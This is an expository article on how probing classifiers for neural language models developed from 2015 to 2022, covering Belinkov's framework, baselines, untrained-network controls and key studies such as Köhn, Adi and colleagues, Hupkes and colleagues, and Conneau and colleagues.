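# How probing methods for neural language models developed, 2018 to 2022

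## What a probing classifier is and how its results are read

A probing classifier is a small classifier trained on the internal states of a neural network to find out whether those states carry information about a given property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The network itself stays fixed while the classifier learns. Probing became one of the standard ways of studying neural language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text. These models handle grammar rather well although nobody programmed its rules into them, and researchers use probing to find out what they have stored in their millions of unlabelled numbers. Probing results are easy to get, and from 2018 to 2022 researchers argued mostly about what they meant.

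### From words to vectors

A language model first turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every word from the vectors in the layer below. A representation is the vector that the network computes for a word or sentence at a given layer. Older methods had no such layers, and GloVe, a widely used collection of word vectors from 2014, has a single vector for "book" in both "read a book" and "book a table". In a language model, the neighbouring words change the vector, so the noun and the verb can have different vectors.

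Networks differ in how they add information from neighbouring words to a word's vector. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the sentence one word at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. A Transformer instead uses self-attention. For each word, it computes weights over other words and mixes their vectors in those proportions. In an example from Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), when a Transformer predicts a verb, the verb's subject may get a high weight even if it is far back in the sentence.

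Two models dominate the early experiments, ELMo and BERT. ELMo, which *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) introduced, joins two LSTM language models of two layers each. One predicts each word from all the words to its left, and the other from all the words to its right. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed at Google, is a Transformer with 12 layers in its smaller version and 24 in its larger one. It learns by filling in hidden words, and every layer has access to the context on both sides. BERT has received a disproportionate share of attention ever since. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models and found that 30% of the results concerned BERT alone, and 58% concerned BERT or one of its variants.

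### The set-up, and one case from sentence to score

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a short critical review in *Computational Linguistics*, gave the method a notation that is still in use. For example, *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) defines its probes in nearly the same symbols.

The original model $f$, trained on an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$, maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$. For a language model, $x$ is a stretch of text and $\hat{y}$ is a predicted word. At layer $l$ the model computes the representation $f_l(x)$, and the probe $g$ maps that representation to $\hat{z}$, a prediction of the property $z$. The probe is trained and tested on a probing dataset, $\mathcal{D}_P$, in which each input is labelled with the correct value of $z$. The property and this labelled data together make up the probing task. Belinkov writes the probe's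 performance, often measured as plain accuracy, as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$. The score depends on all four arguments, so a different probe, different probing data or different training text for the model can each change it.

For example, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) probed for part-of-speech tags on a large scale in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. One of their datasets was the English Web Treebank, which tags each word as a noun, verb, determiner or other part of speech. Suppose it contains the sentence "They book a table for two". The experimenters run the sentence through BERT, keeping its weights frozen, and store the vector for each word at, say, layer 8. (BERT splits some words into pieces; for these, Liu and colleagues used the vector of the last piece.) They label the vector for "book" as "verb", the vector for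 "table" as "noun", and so on through the corpus.

Their probe was linear, which means that it does nothing but weigh and add up the numbers in the representation:

$$\hat{z} = \text{softmax}(W f_l(x) + b)$$

Here $W$ has one row of weights per tag and $b$ has one constant per tag. Together they produce a sum for each tag. The softmax function turns these sums into probabilities, and the probe predicts the most probable tag. (A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, probe adds one or more non-linear layers before the output.) Training compares the predictions with the correct tags and adjusts $W$ and $b$, leaving BERT unchanged. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes through the data, ending sooner if the probe stopped improving. The trained probe is then tested on sentences not used in training. For layer 8 of the smaller BERT, the score was 95.21.

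### What the labels stand for

Part-of-speech tagging is a simple task that assigns each word one label from a short list. Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) supertagging also assigns one label per word, but each label specifies what the word can combine with. The supertag of a transitive verb, (S\NP)/NP, means that the verb combines with a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence. Once every word has its supertag, only a few analyses of the sentence remain possible, so computational linguists describe supertagging as "almost parsing".

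A dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it depends on. In the example, "They" and "table" both depend on "book", as its subject and object, and "a" depends on "table". A probe for these links needs the vectors of both words. Liu and colleagues also gave theirs a third vector, made by multiplying the two element by element. They used it for two tasks, deciding whether a link exists and naming the type of a link already known to exist. For the first task, they matched every true pair with a false one, made of the same dependent and a random word from the sentence, so random guessing scores 50%.

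Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Marie" and a later "she". The expressions can be sentences apart, and grammar alone often does not determine which ones refer to the same thing.

### Is 87.8 a high score?

Belinkov poses this question about a hypothetical experiment, and it cannot be answered without more information. The results of Liu and colleagues show why. They ran the same linear probe on GloVe vectors as on BERT, and for each task they looked up the best published system that did not use pretrained contextual representations.

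| Probing task | Probe on GloVe | Probe on larger BERT, best layer | Best earlier system | What 87.8 would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, web text | 83.93 | 95.80 | 95.82 | a small gain over fixed word vectors |
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 90.49 | 96.73 | 97.96 | worse than fixed word vectors |
| CCG supertags | 71.58 | 94.28 | 94.7 | far above fixed vectors, well short of the best |
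| Function of a preposition (place, time and so on) | 51.54 | 90.13 | 78.29 | better than any earlier system |

(One appendix table in the paper gives 96.73 for the earlier system on web text. The figure of 95.82 appears twice elsewhere and is probably the right one.)

A probe on GloVe has to give "book" the same part-of-speech tag wherever it occurs, yet it still scores 83.93 on web text, because a word's identity usually determines its tag. A probe on the lowest layer of an untrained ELMo, with all its weights random, reaches 77.05 on the same data. Much of a tagging score of 87.8 therefore can't be credited to what the model learned.

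Belinkov groups the comparisons needed to interpret a probe's performance into lower and upper bounds. A lower bound, or baseline, can come from always guessing the most common label, from simpler vectors such as GloVe, or from a randomised copy of the network. For an upper bound, researchers have used human performance, the best published result, or a system built for the task that isn't restricted to frozen representations. Neither bound shows how much the probe could have memorised by itself. Control tasks measure this by training the probe on random labels.

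How to read a probe's score also depends on the measure used. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) evaluates probes that detect unsafe prompts by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Four probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the prompt's text. The probes' lead over that classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on prompts by other writers. At their default threshold, the same probes also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. An AUC of 0.9 doesn't reveal this error rate, because AUC measures how well a probe ranks prompts without setting a threshold for flagging them.

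### What a high score is evidence for

Even with the comparisons in place, a good score could be taken to support at least three claims: that the information is present, that it is easy to extract, and that the model uses it. According to Belinkov, earlier papers took such scores to indicate the "quality" of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these words.

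Presence is the weakest of these, and a good score on unseen data supports it fairly directly. Such a score is evidence of mutual information between the representation and the property. But the evidence concerns the labels in one dataset, which may correlate with something else. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict a writer's proficiency in the language of a text. They did well on texts from familiar collections but lost accuracy on texts from others. The paper's explanation is that the probes had picked up on the language and topic of the texts, which happened to correlate with proficiency. The vectors did contain information that the probes could use, but it was not, or not only, information about proficiency.

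It is harder to show that a representation lacks information. A low score may mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too weak to extract it, as Liu and colleagues pointed out about their own failures. Their linear probe on ELMo scored 29.37 at detecting grammatical errors, while an MLP probe on the same model scored 47.45. The model's own output can also reveal a distinction that a probe detects less well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compared two ways of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, by the probe's scores and by the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences. The probe ranged from 13.4 points worse to 6.89 points better, and it did badly on the small models, so a researcher with only the probing result would have underrated them.

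How easily information can be extracted depends on the probe as well as the representation. Liu and colleagues chose a linear probe, reasoning that if a weighted sum is enough to recover the tags, the information is easy to extract. The argument is reasonable, but it requires a fixed definition of a simple probe, and researchers had not agreed on one.

Probing alone cannot show whether the model uses the information a probe finds, which is what most readers would like to know. The model $f$ is fully trained before training of the probe $g$ begins, and $g$ is trained on stored representations, so the task for which $f$ learned them plays no further part. A layer may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which nothing later in the network uses. Some early work nevertheless assumed that a linear probe would find the features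 on which the network relies. Testing that assumption requires intervening, that is, changing the representation and checking whether the output changes.

The review by Graichen and colleagues provides indirect evidence against the assumption. Of 147 studies with a probing component, 85% reported that they had recovered syntactic information, and the success rate hardly varied from one syntactic phenomenon to another. Yet the models' behaviour is good on agreement and clearly worse on phenomena at the border between syntax and meaning. If probing scores measured what a model can do with its representations, one would expect them to reflect this difference to some degree. The reviewers caution that journals and conferences prefer positive findings, so the 85% is probably inflated. Only 19% of the studies they surveyed, probing or otherwise, used interventions.

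### What a study should report, and what it can look for

Belinkov thinks that probing can still support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another, if the controls are good. He finds absolute claims about the quality of a representation hard to defend. He recommends that a study name the original task, dataset and model, as well as the probing task, dataset and classifier, and that it give an upper and a lower bound. It should also include a control suited to the property, which means random labels for properties of words and, for properties of sentences, a model trained on data in which the property did not vary, so that the model had no reason to learn it.

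The rest of his advice depends on the study's aim, and he does not ask every study to follow all his recommendations. Studies claiming that a property is easy to extract should measure the probe's complexity, those proposing a new kind of probe should show how accuracy trades off against complexity, and those claiming that the model uses the property should intervene. Where one exists, a method without trainable parameters, such as reading syntactic links off the attention weights, avoids the worry about what the probe itself has learned.

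Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023. They suggest that growing awareness of the method's limitations may explain the drop. That may be part of the reason, but in their figures, work on syntax in Transformers also declined overall after 2022, and researchers shifted from BERT-like models to models that predict the next word.

A probe can only find a property $z$ that the experimenter has defined in advance and has data for, labelled by people or a program, and no control removes this limit. Such data exist mostly for English and for a limited set of categories, and the research reflects this. Of the articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 69% dealt with English only, and parts of speech and agreement had received far more study than ellipsis or negation. The choice of property also reflects a prior opinion about what matters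 for the model's task, which Belinkov regards as a possible source of bias. He knew of one attempt to loosen the need to define properties in advance, by Michael, Botha and Tenney in 2020, whose probe formed its own clusters as a step towards predicting a given label. Some of the clusters matched familiar categories, such as whether a noun denotes a person. Others matched nothing that the usual datasets annotate, so a conventional probe would have had no labels for them.

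## The first probes, 2015 to 2017

Probing has no single inventor. Between September 2015 and the end of 2016, seven groups trained small classifiers on the vectors of neural models, using several names for the method. According to Belinkov, their main motive was that the vectors worked well in applications but nobody could interpret them. The groups' specific questions differed.

### Word vectors

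Belinkov names two papers as perhaps the first probing studies. Both appeared at the same conference in Lisbon in September 2015, and both dealt with static word vectors, a type that includes GloVe.

In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained a linear classifier to predict up to seven properties of a word from its vector alone: its part of speech, the part of speech of its head, the type of link between the two, and its gender, case, number and tense. Since earlier evaluations had mostly used English, he compared six kinds of vectors across seven languages, including Basque and Hungarian. Work on parsers, which are programs that determine a sentence's grammatical structure, had suggested that word vectors contained some of the same information as part-of-speech tags, but nobody had checked what it was. Vectors had improved one parser by at most half a point when it also received the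 tags, but by up to four points when it received none.

He had a geometrical reason for using a linear classifier. Let $f_c(x)$ be its weighted sum for class $c$. If class $c$ has the largest sum at two points $x$ and $y$, it also has the largest sum at every point between them, because

$$f_c((1-\lambda)x + \lambda y) = (1-\lambda)f_c(x) + \lambda f_c(y)$$

for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the same holds for the sums of the losing classes. Each class therefore occupies a single convex region. If the classifier does well, the nouns (say) lie together in one part of the space, which Köhn considered a fairly strong finding about its structure. It is weaker in 200 dimensions than it would be in two or three, since a plane in 200 dimensions can separate almost any two groups of up to 201 points. But his vocabularies were much larger than that.

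With 200 dimensions, four kinds of vectors averaged between 80% and 82% over all languages and tasks, while GloVe averaged about 70%. The best method learned from a word's neighbours in the dependency tree rather than in the sentence. Its vectors lost 8 points when cut to ten dimensions, while the others lost 16 to 23. This result is less impressive because a parser had supplied the trees, so the training data already contained syntax.

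Köhn also compared his scores with a baseline that always predicted the most common class, and with an approximate upper bound that gave each word its most frequent label in the training data. A static vector can hardly do better than this upper bound, since it takes no account of context. The better vectors came close to it on every task, but a list of words and their usual labels would have reached it too. Because the same words, with the same vectors, occur in both the training and the test data, a high score could mean that the classifier recognised a category or only that it recognised individual words.

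In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by testing the classifier on words it had never seen. They wanted to know whether vectors that capture vague similarities (Italy is more like Spain than like Germany) also contain specific facts. They predicted entries in FreeBase, a public database of facts, from the vectors of 260 countries and 1,645 cities, using a separate logistic regression, again a linear method, for each attribute. The countries had 707 numerical attributes, such as the fertility rate in a given year, and 247 yes-or-no attributes, such as World Bank membership.

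The researchers scored numerical attributes by the distance between a country's predicted rank and its true rank, divided by the length of the list. Guessing the average gave an error of 0.35 for countries, and the word vectors reduced this to 0.22. A model that received the FreeBase entries themselves as input, and only had to copy them, still had an error of 0.14. On yes-or-no attributes, the vectors scored 0.90, between a baseline of 0.86 and a ceiling of 0.96.

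Of the individual attributes, the classifier predicted latitude and longitude best, with an error of 0.07. It did worse than the baseline on a country's numerical ISO code, which is assigned roughly in alphabetical order. Yet it predicted international calling codes well (0.12 against 0.27), although they look just as arbitrary. It could do this because calling codes follow geography. Codes that start with 2 mostly belong to Africa, and codes that start with 4 to western and northern Europe. The vectors contained a country's location, and the classifier converted it into a calling code, so the good score doesn't show that the vectors stored the codes themselves.

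### Translation systems and sentence vectors

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) moved from probing word vectors to probing the hidden states of translation networks. Earlier translation systems could have syntax built in, but a neural system learns to translate end to end, without an explicit grammar. They asked, "What kind of syntactic information is learned, and how much?" (quoted in Belinkov), and trained classifiers to predict grammatical properties from the hidden states. Their networks were shallow, and Belinkov and colleagues probed deeper ones in 2017. *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax* (2018) extended the procedure to networks trained on tasks other than translation.

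Other researchers studied vectors that represent whole sentences. To study meaning in these vectors, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) proposed what they called a diagnostic method in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*. The method combines simple classification tasks with specially constructed sentences. Constructing sentences, rather than taking them from existing text, lets the experimenter remove accidental cues that would give the answer away. In a follow-up, *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) developed tasks aimed more directly at composition, the way a sentence's meaning is built from its parts.

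Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, chose much simpler properties: a sentence's length, the words it contains and their order. They compared two kinds of sentence vector. The first is the average of the sentence's word vectors, which discards word order. The second comes from an autoencoder, in which one LSTM (the encoder) reads the sentence into a single vector and another (the decoder) tries to reproduce the sentence from that vector.

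"Auxiliary prediction tasks" was their name for the three tests, which used 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia:

- For length, the classifier chose between eight ranges, such as 5 to 8 words. Always choosing the most common range gives 20.1%.
- For word content, it received the sentence vector and a word's vector, and decided whether the word was in the sentence. Chance is 50%.
- For word order, it received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and decided which came first. Chance is again 50%.

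LSTM vectors scored 82% to 87% on length, given enough dimensions, and up to 91% on word order. Averaged vectors did better than LSTM vectors on word content when both had few dimensions, which makes sense because an average mixes the words directly. Averaged vectors also scored 45% to 65% on length and 70% on word order. The word-order score seems impossible, because an average is the same whatever the order of the words.

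Adi and colleagues investigated both surprises. For word order, they removed the sentence vector and had the classifier guess from the two words alone. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points for the averaged vectors but dropped considerably for the LSTM vectors. The classifier had done well with the averaged vectors because it had learned from the word pairs that some English words tend to come before others. When they shuffled the words in each sentence to remove these patterns, accuracy for the averaged vectors fell to chance.

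Length turned out to have a different explanation. Replacing every word with a random one hardly reduced the accuracy, so the classifier was not relying on words typical of long sentences. It could use the size of the vector instead. Suppose, as an idealisation, that word vectors are independent and that each of their $k$ numbers varies around zero with variance $\sigma^2$. The average $\bar{w}$ of $n$ such vectors then has an expected squared length of

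$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{w} \rVert^2 = \frac{k\sigma^2}{n}$$

which shrinks as the sentence grows, because positive and negative values cancel out. Real averages behaved in this way, and the effect levelled off for long sentences, as the formula predicts. Here the information really was in the vector, but only as a by-product of averaging.

The LSTM autoencoder performed about as well on shuffled sentences as on normal ones. For skip-thought vectors, which come from a network trained to predict neighbouring sentences, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 68.2% on length and from 81.1% to 76.5% on word order. The skip-thought encoder evidently depended more on normal English word order.

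Another result supports separate tests of this kind. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how well its decoder reproduces the sentence. That score kept rising as the vectors grew to 1,000 dimensions, while accuracy on word content peaked at 750 and then fell. Adi and colleagues suspect that a larger decoder gets better at guessing plausible words, so the encoder needs to store less about them.

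### A linear classifier at every layer

Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for computer vision in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and called the classifiers "probes". They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting it. Their probes predicted the same classes as the network itself, such as the object in a picture, whereas the language researchers predicted properties that their networks never had to output. Alain and Bengio noted that probes could also predict other labels.

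Their motive was a puzzle about information. Each layer computes its features from the layer below and from nothing else. If $X$ is the class of the picture, $Y$ the features at one layer and $Z$ the features at the next, the data processing inequality states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. A later layer can lose information about the class but never add any. Why, then, have later layers at all? Alain and Bengio answer with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as rows of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would make anyone run. In their view, what a network does is turn information into a form that is easy to use.

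The last layer of an image-classifying network is a linear classifier, so the layers before it must make the classes separable by weighted sums. This gives "easy to use" a natural definition, which a linear probe applies to every earlier layer. Linear probes are also practical because training one is a convex problem with no poor local minima, so an unlucky training run can't explain a bad score. Several people had suggested probes with more layers, which would lose this guarantee, but Alain and Bengio thought adding layers was premature.

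On ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from layer to layer. It was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the last. To keep the probes small, the experimenters reduced each layer to one number per channel. This favoured the deeper layers, because the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048 and gives the probe more inputs. But the error also fell between layers of equal width, for example from 0.77 to 0.51 over the six blocks with 1,024 channels, so width cannot be the whole explanation. Alain and Bengio were surprised that the error fell so regularly below the last layer, since the training objective applies only to that layer.

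Researchers could also use probes to find faults in a network. One experiment used a deliberately flawed network of 128 layers, with a shortcut around the first half. The network learned its task, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

Two of their remarks anticipate later disputes. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at the later layers, so random layers were enough to make the digits easier to separate. They also warned that a probe with too many inputs can fit anything, even random labels, which would make its readings meaningless.

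Researchers still put linear classifiers after each layer, now in large language models. *LPASS* (2025), which covers models that detect vulnerabilities in code, describes the technique in much the same terms and gives the number of lines in a program as an example of a property to predict.

### Testing two hypotheses about arithmetic

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) studied how a network arrives at its answer. The group coined the name "diagnostic classifier" and had already used it in the title of a 2016 workshop paper.

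They chose arithmetic, a language in which every expression has an indisputable meaning, its value. Its words are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, the plus and minus signs, and the two brackets. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network similar to an LSTM, read each expression one symbol at a time and updated a state of 15 numbers. After the last symbol, a linear layer predicted the value from this state. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most of the 20 trained GRUs also handled lengths that were not in the training data, with errors that grew slowly as the expressions got longer.

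Inspecting the network's 15 units one by one did not explain how it did the calculations. In the best GRU, two units changed sharply whenever the calculation switched between adding and subtracting, but one of them had hardly any effect on the output. Hupkes and colleagues therefore specified two procedures the network might be following.

The recursive strategy solves each bracket separately. At an opening bracket it stores the subtotal and the pending operator and restarts from zero. At the closing bracket it retrieves them and combines the old subtotal with the new one. The cumulative strategy keeps a single running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. Besides that total, it needs to track only whether it is adding or subtracting, which the paper calls the mode. A minus sign reverses the mode, an opening bracket saves it and a closing bracket restores it. In effect, this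 strategy removes the brackets and computes 8 − 5 + 7 + 2.

For the expression (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)), the two strategies require the following contents after each symbol:

| Symbol | Recursive: subtotal | Mode | Saved subtotals and modes | Cumulative: total | Mode | Saved modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | + | (0, +) | 0 | + | + |
| 8 | 8 | + | (0, +) | 8 | + | + |
| − | 8 | − | (0, +) | 8 | − | + |
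| ( | 0 | + | (0, +) (8, −) | 8 | − | +, − |
| ( | 0 | + | (0, +) (8, −) (0, +) | 8 | − | +, −, − |
| 5 | 5 | + | (0, +) (8, −) (0, +) | 3 | − | +, −, − |
| − | 5 | − | (0, +) (8, −) (0, +) | 3 | + | +, −, − |
| 7 | −2 | − | (0, +) (8, −) (0, +) | 10 | + | +, −, − |
| ) | −2 | + | (0, +) (8, −) | 10 | − | +, − |
| − | −2 | − | (0, +) (8, −) | 10 | + | +, − |
| 2 | −4 | − | (0, +) (8, −) | 12 | + | +, − |
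| ) | 12 | − | (0, +) | 12 | − | + |
| ) | 12 | + | none | 12 | + | none |

Both strategies reach 12, so the network's answer doesn't show which one it used, but the intermediate values can. After the 7, a network using the recursive strategy should have −2 somewhere in its state, and one using the cumulative strategy should have 10. The saved modes also matter, because only they record whether the cumulative strategy should add or subtract the final 2. It adds the 2 here, but would have to subtract it if the expression began with 8 + instead of 8 −.

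Hupkes and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the states of their best GRU to predict the recursive subtotal, the cumulative total and the cumulative mode after every symbol. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions for the cumulative total correlated at 0.95 with the true values, compared with 0.52 for the recursive subtotal. The classifier for the mode was right at least 98% of the time on expressions of up to five numbers, and 93% of the time on those with nine.

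The fit was imperfect. The cumulative strategy needs its saved modes for expressions that branch to the left, such as (((1 − 2) − 3) − 4), but never for those that branch to the right, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). Right-branching expressions should therefore be easier, but the classifiers did badly on them. The GRU's own answers were also worse on these expressions, so the classifiers may have failed partly because the network did not contain the correct total. The predicted totals also changed smoothly with every symbol, whereas the strategy's total jumps at each number and is otherwise constant. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy but takes in information more gradually.

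This experiment used a probe to decide between rival hypotheses. The network, the type of classifier and the expressions were the same for both, so a general weakness in the set-up would not obviously favour one of them. A running total may still have been easier to predict than a subtotal that keeps resetting, whatever the network had learned, and repeating the test on an untrained GRU would have helped to rule this out. Even so, the two results together, 0.95 and 0.52, are far more informative than 0.95 alone. Most later probing studies instead took one property from linguistics, such as part of speech, and tested whether a probe could recover it, with no competing account of what the network might be doing.

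### How the first studies interpreted their scores

Adi and colleagues started from the premise that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, or does not encode it in a useful way, given how people are likely to use the vector. Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy to suggest that the information was absent from the state. But a linear probe would also score low on the hexadecimal code of the lion, even though the code contains the information.

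They also took high probe accuracy to indicate that the network computes the information in question. This is plausible for their arithmetic network, which could use the running total to reach its answer. But other results from the same years show that the inference does not hold in general. Probes scored 70% on word order from averaged vectors, which do not store word order, and recovered telephone codes from country vectors.

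Some of the checks that probing needs existed by 2017, but researchers introduced each one in response to a single odd result. Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector because a result of 70% looked wrong, and did not suggest that every study should do the same. They also noticed that a carelessly built word-content task led classifiers to memorise which words usually had the answer "yes". They fixed this by drawing the absent words from words present in other sentences, but nobody measured how much a given probe could memorise.

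The choice of probe received little scrutiny either. Köhn, Alain and Bengio, and Hupkes and colleagues all used linear classifiers, each for a different reason. Adi and colleagues tried networks with one, two and three layers and kept the most accurate, which had one hidden layer. This is a reasonable way to find out what a vector contains, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the probe itself. Hupkes and colleagues wrote that a more complex classifier might infer features that the network does not use, and they relied on linearity as a safeguard. None of these groups used an intervention to test whether that safeguard worked.

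The problem of word identity in Köhn's experiment has also persisted. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises it again for Transformers and addresses it by reversing the probe, reconstructing the model's representations from features such as word identity and grammatical category. If leaving out the category makes the reconstruction worse even when word identity is included, the representation contains grammatical information that word identity does not explain.

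## Baselines and untrained networks, 2018

The early studies had checked their probes only when a score looked odd. In 2018, two papers made baseline comparisons part of the design, and each included a network with random weights. These untrained networks scored close to the trained ones on several tasks, which showed that much of a good probing score can come from the input, the architecture and the probe itself.

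### What each comparison rules out

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. It receives no input, so a probe that clearly beats it must have used some information in the representation, though the comparison does not show what that information was.

For properties of words, a stricter baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag in the training data. On news text from the Penn Treebank, this gets 89.9% of the part-of-speech tags right. Köhn had used this baseline's accuracy as an upper bound for static vectors, but it is a lower bound for a language model, because only accuracy above it can be evidence of information from the surrounding words.

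Averaged word vectors, which ignore word order, also serve as a baseline for sentence encoders. If a probe does no better on an encoder's sentence vectors than on these averages, the probe provides no evidence that those vectors encode anything beyond the individual words.

An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, so its vectors have the same size and depend on the same surrounding words. If a probe's scores on the two networks differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from training. Some researchers call a network "untrained" when they keep pretrained word vectors at the input and randomise only the layers above, while others randomise everything.

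Human upper bounds help researchers avoid the opposite mistake of underrating the network. If a fifth of the labels are wrong or debatable, 80% may be the highest score one can reasonably expect.

### Ten tasks for sentence vectors

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, published ten probing tasks for sentence vectors. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a large collection of books, with equal numbers for each label. The probe receives only the sentence vector. In Adi and colleagues' word-order test, the probe also received word vectors, which gave away part of the answer.

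Several controls remove shortcuts. Long sentences usually have deeper parse trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled the sentences to break this link. A classifier given only a sentence's length then scored 18.1% on tree depth, compared with 17.9% for always guessing the most common label. In the tense and number tasks, the words that carry the answer in the test sentences never do so in the training sentences, so the probe can't simply memorise them. In the task with replaced words, the new word appears next to its neighbours about as often as the original did.

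The group probed three encoders. Two were bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), which read the sentence in both directions, as ELMo does. BiLSTM-last keeps the final state, while BiLSTM-max takes the largest value of each dimension across all words. The third encoder, a gated convolutional network, combines neighbouring words in small windows over eight layers.

Conneau and colleagues trained a separate copy of each encoder on each of seven tasks, such as translating English into French, reproducing the sentence, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An eighth copy kept its random weights. All copies received the same pretrained word vectors, so even the untrained copy's input contained learned information.

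The table gives accuracies in per cent. Both network columns are for BiLSTM-max, and the trained network is the English–French translation encoder. The probes were MLPs, except on word content, where a linear probe did better.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Most common label | Averaged vectors | Untrained | Trained | Human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | one of six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
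| Word content | which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Tree depth | longest path in the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | sequence of the largest phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Bigram shift | whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense | tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
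| Subject number | singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object number | singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Semantic odd man out (SOMO) | whether a random noun or verb has replaced another | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | whether two clauses have swapped places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

### How well random weights did

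On tree depth, the translation encoder scores 33.8 points above a baseline that always predicts the most common label, and the untrained encoder scores 28.3 points above it. On tense, the two encoders are practically equal, but averaged word vectors also score 89.1, so neither encoder adds much to the information in the individual words. Averaging works well here because the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences, and the average reflects that majority.

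The scores on tense also exceed the human bound. For tasks with automatic labels, one author checked 200 test sentences and used the share of correct labels as the bound. With so few sentences, the 85% bound for tense could be off by about 5 points either way. A probe can also exceed the bound by reproducing the mistakes of the parser that supplied the labels. The encoders trained to output parse trees exceeded it on most of these tasks, and Conneau and colleagues concluded that these encoders had learned to imitate the parser's errors.

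SOMO is the most puzzling case. Averaged vectors score only 54.2, while the untrained BiLSTM-max does as well as the trained one. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". Part of their explanation is that an untrained LSTM multiplies its state by the same random matrix at every step, so a word's effect on the vector depends on its position. Information about position could help a probe detect swapped words, but it shouldn't help with SOMO, where the replaced word can be anywhere. They suspected that other properties of the architecture were involved and left the question open.

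Three results cast doubt on the SOMO data. Seven of the eight BiLSTM-max encoders scored between 73.2 and 73.6, regardless of what they had learned. A classifier based on single words scored 38.0, well below chance, which means that the words did predict the label, but in the opposite direction from training. This is probably because no word used as a replacement in the training sentences is used as one again in the test sentences, so a word that the classifier has learned to associate with tampering can appear there only as an original word. The researchers also could not make sense of the untrained network's errors. It rated 83% of a sample as tampered with when the true share was 52%. The probe probably relied on something in the random vectors other than information about which words fit.

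The other untrained encoders did much worse on some tasks. BiLSTM-last scored 51.1 on SOMO, and the convolutional network scored 47.5 on top constituents, about 20 points below averaged vectors. A trained network therefore needs to be compared with an untrained network of the same architecture.

Vector size also matters, because a probe with more inputs has more weights to adjust. The averaged vectors had only 300 numbers, fewer than the encoders' vectors. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, separated the effect of size from that of the encoder on ten applied tasks, such as sorting questions by type. They used one random matrix to expand every word vector from 300 to 4,096 numbers, then pooled the results without regard to word order. On question types, accuracy rose from 81.5% for plain averages to 88.8%. InferSent, a trained BiLSTM-max with vectors of the same size, reached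 90.8%. Most of its apparent advantage over plain averages could therefore be obtained without word order or a trained encoder.

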